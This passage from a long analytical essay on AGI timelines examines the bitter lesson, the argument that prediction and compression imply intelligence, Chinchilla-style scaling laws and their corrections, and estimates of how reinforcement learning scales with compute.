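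Later models did without some of that structure. The review *AI-driven insights into protein misfolding and innate immunity in neurodegenerative diseases* notes that AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced the main block of the network with a simplified one. Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple went much further in *SimpleFold* (2025), replacing the related sequences, the array of pairs and the triangle updates with standard transformer blocks. Instead of building in the treatment of orientation, they randomly rotated the training structures so that the network could learn it. They report that their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, is competitive with the best existing systems on standard tests.

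That model learned from about 9 million structures predicted by earlier systems, including AlphaFold, as well as from experimental ones. Some of the knowledge DeepMind had built into AlphaFold therefore reached the simpler network through its training data, much as Brooks would have expected. The result looks like an example of the bitter lesson, five years later, but it does not show that a plain transformer could have matched AlphaFold in 2020, when those predictions did not exist.

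So a hybrid solved the problem first and then helped a more general method catch up. AGI could arrive the same way, so the first system to reach it may not be the kind that works best in the long run.

### Sutton on language models

Many people use the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton, who wrote it, told Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that he thinks they are on the wrong path.

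One of Sutton's objections is that language models have no goal. He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A chess program can judge a move by whether it helps to win. Predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world, so Sutton doesn't count it as a goal. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing for a model to say and nothing it could check its beliefs against. Patel pointed out that RL gives models the goal of solving mathematics problems, and that they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but considered it a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

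He thinks this learning should come from experience, with an agent that acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so an unexpected event does not change them.

His remaining objection is that language models depend on human data. They use massive amounts of compute, in line with the lesson, but only "up to the limits of the Internet". They are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and they improve as more of it is added, which reminds Sutton of the earlier cases. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton said that nothing rules this out in principle, but in practice people become attached to the human-knowledge approach and lose to others with more scalable methods.

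In the 2026 podcast, Sutton gave language models more credit. He told Sequoia Capital that they were a scientific breakthrough in the use of language and both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, but represented only about "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That year he founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying that current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas", so he plainly rejects the view that scaling current methods is enough. He now has a commercial interest in being right, though he held this view before he started the company.

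His doubts about language models do not commit him to long timelines. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia that this could be possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms.

### Pretraining as a starting point

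A few days after the interview, Patel gave a fuller reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he argues that imitation and RL are complementary. RL can only reinforce success if the model sometimes succeeds, and a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program. Pretraining on human text makes some early attempts good enough to earn a reward, and the model then learns from whether its answers are right. Patel argues that developers could not have reached Olympiad-level mathematics by RL from scratch.

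Patel also uses Go as evidence. AlphaZero did better without human games, but AlphaGo had used them and was still superhuman. So the first AGI could use human data even if such data may eventually prove unnecessary. Patel borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which are finite, but an economy could not have gone from water wheels to solar panels without them.

Pretraining followed by RL is a general method by the standards of the 2019 essay, because developers can apply one procedure to any text and any task they can score, and it can use a lot of compute. Sutton also counted speech recognition as a success for the lesson, although its "huge training sets" consisted of human speech. In 2025 he applied a stricter test and objected to the source of the data as well as to hand-built rules. His new objection is close to the one Brooks had made against him.

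The stricter test may still be the right one for the future. Patel concedes that people build the environments in which models do RL, and that models learn nothing from the large amount of compute used to run them. AlphaZero could also play endless games of Go under known rules, an advantage that most work lacks. Learning from scratch is much harder without an accurate simulator that takes little compute to run, which strengthens Patel's case for starting with human text. The lack of such simulators also means that RL on checkable tasks may not extend easily to the rest of the world, which is Sutton's concern.

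### What the lesson adds to a forecast

For someone with short timelines, the bitter lesson is a reason to bet on learning and search methods that can use more compute, and to doubt that hand-written knowledge will outperform them where people cannot state what they know. The lesson is a historical generalisation with exceptions. Sutton himself told Patel that it describes "a particular period in history" and may not apply to the next seventy years.

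The bitter lesson gives no reason to expect AGI by any particular date. Predicting a date would require estimating how much compute AGI needs and how quickly developers will get it, and judging whether they already have an algorithm that can use it. Someone who accepted the lesson when Deep Blue beat Kasparov could have predicted that search and learning would also succeed at Go, but not that it would take another twenty years.

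## Intelligence as prediction and compression

The second of the six beliefs is that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text describes. This offers a reason why learning to predict text should produce general intelligence, which the bitter lesson's case for methods that can use more compute does not provide. Supporters often make the argument in terms of compression, because a program that predicts a file well can also store it in less space.

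### Why better prediction makes a smaller file

A lossless compressor shrinks a file so that the recipient can recover it exactly. It gives shorter codes to more likely symbols. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that the average code length is shortest when a symbol of probability *p* gets −log₂ *p* bits. A language model's loss uses the same formula to measure surprise, so the loss in bits is also the average number of bits per token that an ideal coder would need using the model's predictions.

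Suppose a model gives the next three letters of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The coder needs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits to store them. If a better model gives each of these letters a probability of 1/2, the coder needs only 3 bits. For a book of a million characters, lowering the loss from 2 bits per character to 1 shrinks the compressed file from 250 kilobytes to 125.

Real coders can get very close to the ideal length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) shows how, using a method called arithmetic coding to encode the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of what remains, from 0.09 to 0.36. After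 X and the final I, the interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. The coder then writes the binary digits 0101010, which identify a range inside that interval. The string takes 7 bits instead of 32, and a recipient with the same model can decode it by repeating the divisions.

Any compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a letter makes the compressed file *k* bits longer, one can treat 2^−*k* as that letter's probability. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate text with gzip, a common file compressor. Its continuations of a Wikipedia article were gibberish, while those from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, were fluent. Poor prediction requires no understanding, so the belief that links prediction to understanding has to be about very good prediction.

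### Solomonoff and Hutter

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines the predictions of every possible prediction program. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ(*q*), so simple programs count for more, and programs that predict the data well come to dominate. For any text *x*, the ideal predictor's code length satisfies

−log₂ *S*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *q*(*x*) + ℓ(*q*).

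If a 10,000-bit program predicts a million-character text well, Solomonoff's predictor will do at most 0.01 bits per character worse on average, even if nobody has identified that program beforehand. No actual computer can run the full procedure.

Marcus Hutter, now at DeepMind, designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses this predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2006 he also launched a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, used as a sample of human knowledge. He and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That ability requires prediction, but it also requires having goals, which Sutton thinks language models lack.

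### The pretraining argument

Solomonoff's ideal predictor can't be built, but Gwern applies similar reasoning to real networks trained on text. People write using logic, knowledge of cause and effect, memory and a sense of what others are thinking, and all of these influence which words come next. A network learns the easy patterns first, and can then lower its loss further only by learning harder ones.

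Gwern gives rough figures for the stages, based on watching small networks that predict one character at a time. He says the numbers are only for illustration.

| Bits per character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Just under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
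| About 2 | Enough word order and grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, with passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Prediction as good as a person's |

Most of the fall in loss comes from learning spelling and vocabulary. Later stages of learning matter far more to a reader but hardly change the average loss. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" (or "he") likes sweet things. A network that hasn't learned how names relate to pronouns gives each word a probability of one half, which adds one bit to the loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so predicting the pronoun perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.014 bits per character, even though every human reader would notice the mistake. A story might also call someone alive and then dead ten sentences later, and Gwern estimates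 that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

Gwern concludes that the last bits of prediction error are the most valuable to remove. The gap between a good model and a person may be only a few tenths of a bit, but it comes from the model's mistakes about causes, motives and the direction of an argument. He sees no way to deny that a model understands if it can predict the next character of every string as well as a person can.

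"Every string" is a much stronger condition than an average loss of 0.7. A model that knows more names, dates and stock phrases than any person could match the human average while reasoning worse. The human figure is also uncertain. Gwern quotes a 1951 estimate by Shannon of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, based on people guessing letters. And if serious errors add so little to the loss, training corrects them only weakly. Gwern worried that a network might keep absorbing facts indefinitely without learning to reason.

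*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) notes that Sutskever has used compression to explain why learning without labels works. His best-known example, from 2019, is a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. If a model can predict the name, he argues, it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. Reliable predictions across many different mysteries would take more than knowing the conventions of the genre, such as that the obvious suspect is usually innocent, though a model that knew only those might do fairly well.

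A mystery writer doesn't have to solve the mystery, because the writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a predictor can learn skills that weren't used to produce its data. They tested the idea with sequences of 512 symbols, each generated from a random table of the probabilities that one of eight symbols would follow another. They showed a transformer the table with part of it missing, followed by the sequence. The generating program only had to look up each probability, but the transformer had to infer the missing ones from the symbols it had seen so far. The transformer learned first to use the visible entries and later to infer the missing ones, and its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both.

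In another of their experiments, the hidden information was scrambled by a simple rule that was hard to reverse. The model still succeeded, but the compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Good prediction may therefore require a skill that takes far too much compute to learn.

### Four steps from loss to AGI

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

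1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without new conceptual advances.
2. It could fall all the way to the intrinsic entropy of text, the randomness that remains once a model has found every pattern.
3. Modelling text perfectly would require a large share of all human abilities.
4. Lower loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepts the first three, though he admits there is little evidence either way on the second, since progress could stop at patterns too hard for the network. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. *Know Your Limits* (2025) approaches the question through compression, on the grounds that a more efficient compressor also estimates the entropy more accurately.

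For the third step, he asks the reader to imagine the hardest texts in the training data. Predicting them perfectly would mean writing a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, or both sides of a debate between leading economists, with each one's arguments and biases. It would also mean reproducing people's mistakes, because the model's task is to continue the text as its writer would. A model may therefore have learned more than its answers to ordinary prompts suggest.

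He disputes the fourth step. Even if enough compute would eventually turn a language model into an AGI, the first three steps do not establish how much is enough. A noticeably smarter model might need ten times more compute, or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. Most of the important abilities could also emerge only when the loss is very close to the entropy of text, where differences between models are too small to measure without enormous test sets.

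This fourth step matters most for forecasting AGI, because the others describe what is possible in the limit and would be equally true if AGI were five years away or forever out of reach. Fitted loss curves can help with the first step, but they don't predict what a given fall in loss brings. Gwern once extrapolated such a curve, "irresponsibly" by his own account, and found that matching human prediction would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, far more than the largest training runs of 2025 used. But a model could become very useful, or even reach AGI with the help of other training, long before it predicts text as well as a person.

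In 2021 the main evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist was not convinced, because on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller. The comparison was uneven because BERT-Large had extra training on each task, while GPT-3 saw only some examples in its prompt. He thought larger models might be improving partly because they were better at guessing from the prompt what they were supposed to do. Either the prompts greatly understated what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little, and he thought prompting could not show which.

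He published the essay as an unfinished draft and noted that he no longer fully endorsed it. Models have since become far more capable with feasible increases in compute, which supports something like the fourth step. But developers also added reinforcement learning and inference compute, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from lower pretraining loss.

### Language models as file compressors

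Delétang and colleagues also measured how well language models compress data unlike their training text. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They compared Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model trained mainly on text, with standard compressors and with small transformers they had trained only on Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

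| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but its ranking is the same.)

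The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech, while Chinchilla compressed both better than the formats designed for them. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which Chinchilla adapted to the patterns in each 2,048-byte piece while processing it. Chinchilla's result is good evidence that a large model trained on broad text acquires prediction skills that work elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence of understanding, since a predictor can save many bits by predicting that neighbouring pixels will be similar. When the researchers used Chinchilla to complete pictures, the results were less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent.

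These percentages also exclude the model's size. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so a compressed file that included them would be roughly 140 times the size of the original gigabyte of data. The theoretical link between compression and good explanation depends on counting the program as well as the data, as Solomonoff's formula does. A model this large would need to compress terabytes of data before the savings could offset its size.

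### Compression and benchmark scores

If compression reflects intelligence, better compressors should also do better on tests. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this with 31 public language models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They measured each model's bits per character on web pages, Python code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them, and gave all the models the same amount of context.

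The average benchmark score fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93. Compression therefore accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores among these models, and the line's predictions were typically off by about 3 percentage points. The correlation was around −0.95 within each of the three subject areas. Models with quite different architectures fell near the same line.

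The relationship was much weaker when the text did not match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics fit because those models showed signs of training on benchmark questions. The study covered only models that had no further training after pretraining and were already good enough to attempt the tasks, and it tested them only on short and medium-length inputs.

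The correlation across models is useful evidence for nostalgebraist's fourth step, because test scores rose with feasible reductions in loss. It does not show that better compression causes better scores, since more compute and better data should improve both. It also provides little evidence about the final few tenths of a bit, because none of these models had reached human-level prediction.

A straight line also doesn't quite match Gwern's idea that the last bits are the most valuable, since it implies that equal reductions in loss always add the same number of points. A later study of models for programming, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), used a wider range of languages and tasks and found a logarithmic relationship instead. If scores rise with the negative logarithm of bits per character, equal reductions add more points as loss gets lower, which is closer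 to Gwern's view. The two relationships predict different scores for models outside the range tested.

### Predicting well without learning the law

A model can predict accurately without finding the principle behind the data. Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that models learned to predict orbits but did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. Similarly, ancient astronomers could forecast the positions of planets with combinations of circles, but those circles would not have helped them work out the path of a cannonball.

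Gwern could reply that orbits are narrow training data and that a model would need the real law to predict planets, cannonballs and tides together. This is plausible but as hard to test as the claim that robotics only lacked data.

Finzi and colleagues propose measuring separately how much structure a model has learned. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit *T*, they choose the one that minimises

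|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where the first term is the length of the program and the second is the average number of bits it needs to encode the data *X*. They call the length of the winning program the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits its time-bounded entropy. Random passwords have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn from them. The source code of an algorithm has more structure for a model to extract. Loss measures only the unpredictable part, so two models trained on different data can have the same loss but differ greatly in what they can reuse.

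They tested this on a large collection of online chess games. One model was trained on the moves followed by the final position, which it could compute from the moves. The other was trained on the final position followed by the moves, which is a harder prediction task and gave a higher loss, but it learned more structure by their measure. After further training on new tasks, it matched the first model at chess puzzles and was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead. So when the training data differ, the model with the lower loss is not always the more capable one.

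Epiplexity may also help explain why text has been so useful for pretraining. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images and estimated that text had the most learnable structure. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. These estimates come from fairly small models, and epiplexity measures how much a model has learned but not whether what it has learned will be relevant to a given task.

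### Brute force and the efficiency of learning

A machine with unlimited computing power is a difficult case for the view that good prediction requires understanding. It could run every program, as Solomonoff's predictor does, and make excellent predictions without forming any of the concepts people use. Given a way to check proofs, it could also prove theorems by trying every possible proof, without studying mathematics.

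Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, analyse this second kind of machine. An old result by Leonid Levin and Solomonoff guarantees a universal solver whose running time satisfies

*T*_U(*x*) ≤ 2^ℓ(*A*) *T*_A(*x*),

where *A* is the best solver for the task and ℓ(*A*) is its length in bits. If *A* is only 100 bits long, the universal solver could take up to 10³⁰ times longer. On their account, learning is useful because it cuts this time: each bit of information that the training data share with the solution can make the search up to twice as fast. If time costs nothing, there is no need to learn. Achille and Soatto warn that scaling could therefore produce "savants" that solve more and more problems by brute force while gaining less insight. They suggest measuring success per unit of time or compute. Their results apply to tasks with a reliable check, which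 excludes much ordinary work.

Finzi and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment with a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Their rule produces patterns that move and collide. A model predicting a later state directly at first learned more structure as they gave it more compute, probably by recognising more of these patterns. Past a certain amount of compute, a model that wrote out the intermediate steps did better, likely by applying the simple rule repeatedly, and the measured structure dropped sharply. They expect this drop to be rare with natural data, where a model can seldom find a short exact rule. At realistic scales, more compute should usually lead a model to find more structure.

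François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI systems, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this standard, a low loss is not enough to show that a model is intelligent, because it measures how well the model predicts but not how much data it needed to learn. A system that needs trillions of tokens to learn a skill is less intelligent than one that learns it from a few examples, even if they end up equally good at it.

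A predictor's efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. Solomonoff's predictor is extremely efficient with data, since its total loss exceeds that of the best program by at most a fixed number of bits, but it needs unlimited compute. Language models are inefficient with data during pretraining but can be very efficient with it during in-context learning.

Compression can reflect how efficiently a model learns if the score covers the whole learning process instead of only the finished model. In prequential coding, a model starts untrained and encodes each piece of data before learning from it, so its early mistakes add to the total. Suppose two models average 3 bits per character while learning and 1 bit afterwards, over a text of a million characters. If the first needs 100,000 characters to learn and the second needs 500,000, their totals are 1.2 million and 2 million bits. The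 faster learner compresses the text better, even though both models reach the same final loss. This score is much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than the final loss on which most of the scaling argument relies.

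## Scaling laws and what they predict

The third of the six beliefs is that performance improves regularly as compute grows. Most of the evidence for it comes from scaling laws, and the best-tested ones describe loss.

### Measuring a scaling law

Researchers train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute and measure each one's loss on text it has not seen. They plot loss (*L*) against compute (*C*) on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples. If the points fall on a straight line, loss follows a power law, as error did in Baidu's experiments: *L* = *kC*^−*b*. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−*b*. The researchers extend the line, then train a much larger model to see whether its loss falls on the line.

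*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and compute, with some of these trends covering more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range. The exponent for compute was about −0.05, so doubling the compute lowered the loss by about 3%.

GPT-3 tested the trend at a larger scale. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and plotted them together with six smaller ones. Their fitted line is

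*L* = 2.57 *C*^−0.048,

where *C* is in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each) and *L* is in nats per token. Since 10^−0.048 is about 0.895, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 10%. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a loss of 1.73. The models extended Kaplan and colleagues' trend by two orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure from it.

This formula cannot hold forever, because it falls towards zero, and loss cannot go below the entropy of text.

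### Balancing model size and data

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to check this advice. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. At every budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest loss, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text. The best size increased with the budget, and the results showed that model size and training data should grow in roughly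 equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it gradually so that the network settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so the loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. Their models were also smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

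DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in the experiment. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text tested.

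### Chinchilla's formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The floor *E* estimates that entropy. The other terms are the loss due to the model's limited size and its limited training. For Chinchilla itself, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

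With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

The reducible part of the loss, everything above the floor, has halved from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss has fallen by only about 6%.

GPT-3's formula predicts a 20% fall in loss for the same hundredfold increase. Chinchilla's formula predicts about 21% if the starting point is a small model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens. The two formulas nearly agree at that scale but diverge as the loss approaches the floor. A straight line can therefore fit small models well and still overstate how much the loss will fall for larger ones.

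### Correcting the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this formula. Without the original data, they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. They left out five outliers and refitted the curve:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

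The published constants fitted the recovered data badly for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as one of them later confirmed, and their article rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The early stop also produced error margins so small that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the team had fewer than 500.

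The main advice survived. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. (As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run.)

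With the corrected formula, a hundredfold increase from Chinchilla's compute removes 56% of the reducible loss but lowers the total by only 4.4%. The correction also raises the estimate of the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. That difference of 0.13 nats is about as large as the entire improvement the original formula predicts from a hundred times more compute. Estimates of how much is left to gain are therefore much less certain than the smooth curve suggests.

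Other work supports this caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that extrapolates with smaller errors than Chinchilla's in most of its tests.

### Whether the returns are poor

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this "poor but predictable scaling" in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). On Kaplan and colleagues' graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times more compute. If accuracy is defined as 1/*L*, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that steeply. Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, but this doesn't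 change his conclusion, because it lowers the compute needed at each point on the curve without making the curve less steep.

The millionfold figure depends on counting the whole loss, including the part no model can remove. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described it as the increase in compute needed to halve "the amount of this error that's remaining". But by Chinchilla's formula, halving the removable error takes only about a hundredfold increase, and no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.94, because the floor is 1.69. The returns therefore look very different depending on which quantity is halved, and neither quantity measures how useful a model is.

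People more impressed by scaling reply that small drops in loss have brought large practical gains. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss led to consistent improvements across a broad range of language tasks. One was LAMBADA, in which a model must use the context of a whole paragraph to predict its last word. Critics had argued that much bigger models were not the way forward, since a recent doubling of model size had raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 raised the best score from 68% to 76% without examples in its prompt, and to 86% with them.

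DeepMind trained Chinchilla and Gopher with the same amount of compute. On web text, Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte and Gopher's was 0.691, a difference of about 3.5%. Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. But it was also trained on more than four times as much text, which should help on a knowledge test, and DeepMind had slightly improved the training procedure. A small difference in loss can therefore accompany a large difference in scores, but this comparison doesn't show that it always will.

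Ord accepts much of this. He agrees that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were clear advances, though each used about 70 times more compute than its predecessor. He also thinks that real-world value may rise much faster than technical measures of quality. In his view, Sutskever and Amodei were impressed because there was so much room to increase spending. A large company could afford a run even thousands of times larger than any before, and the result could be worth the cost. Their disagreement with Ord is mostly about how much the next reduction in loss will be worth and how long companies can pay for it.

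### Limits of a power law

A straight line describes the results over the range researchers tested, but it does not show where the trend will end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their own line of best results bent slightly. Fits to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different predictions, and they left this discrepancy for later work.

The formula also assumes that developers will have enough training data. Using one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best use of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is to train a model with a trillion parameters on 26.5 trillion tokens. With about a hundred times more compute, the estimate rises to 292 trillion tokens. They expected their results to hold for other datasets only if a model sees each piece of text no more than once. A developer who runs out of new text therefore can't assume that training on repeated text will lower the loss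 as much as the formula predicts.

A loss curve does not show which abilities a model will gain, since the same reduction in loss could come from better arithmetic or from remembering more street names.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning and into longer reasoning at inference. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, announced in September 2024, to reason at length. It published a graph for each kind of compute, and in both, o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

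OpenAI's main releases of 2025 show the change of emphasis. It presented GPT-4.5, in February, largely as the product of bigger pretraining, and GPT-5, in August, as a system that could reason at length on hard questions. They are a poor test of whether pretraining still works, because OpenAI has not published either model's loss or training compute. A tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute should lower loss by less than 4%, so a model could seem like a modest improvement for its size and still fit the scaling curve exactly. The change shows that OpenAI expected better returns from reasoning at the time, but not that larger pretraining runs had stopped reducing loss.

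Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for RL. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the right answer, which can never exceed 1. They therefore fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R* is the pass rate after *C* units of RL compute and *R*₀ is the starting rate. *A* is the ceiling the method approaches, *C*_mid is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. (*A* and *B* are unrelated to Chinchilla's constants.) If *B* is 1, a run with ten times *C*_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase raises that share by only 8 percentage points.

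Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other popular changes mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in longer ones.

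This makes RL more predictable, but the test was much easier than Chinchilla's. The researchers extrapolated to only twice the compute, compared with nearly 200 times for Chinchilla, and studied only mathematics and code. The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model, recipe and set of problems, not to RL in general. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, highlights that a larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretraining may therefore raise the returns to RL, in which case the two kinds of scaling would complement each other as much as they compete.

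Amodei made a broader claim to Patel, that RL scores rise with the logarithm of training time across "a wide variety of RL tasks", but he gave no figures for them. His claim and the S-shaped curve can both be right, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. The straight part alone therefore cannot show whether the trend will continue for several more tenfold increases in training time or is about to flatten.

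### Ord's estimate for RL

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord used OpenAI's graphs to compare the effects of inference compute and RL compute. On o1's AIME graphs, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so he estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A graph for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, shows a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

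He then compares RL with pretraining in three steps:

1. Each new GPT generation, up to GPT-4, used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the last.
2. Two earlier studies estimate that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute.
3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

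RL is inefficient partly because it provides little information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may get only a single right-or-wrong signal for a long attempt. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up RL at first added little to total training compute because developers had used so little for RL. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by less than 10%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that other companies were close. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL before it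 became too expensive.

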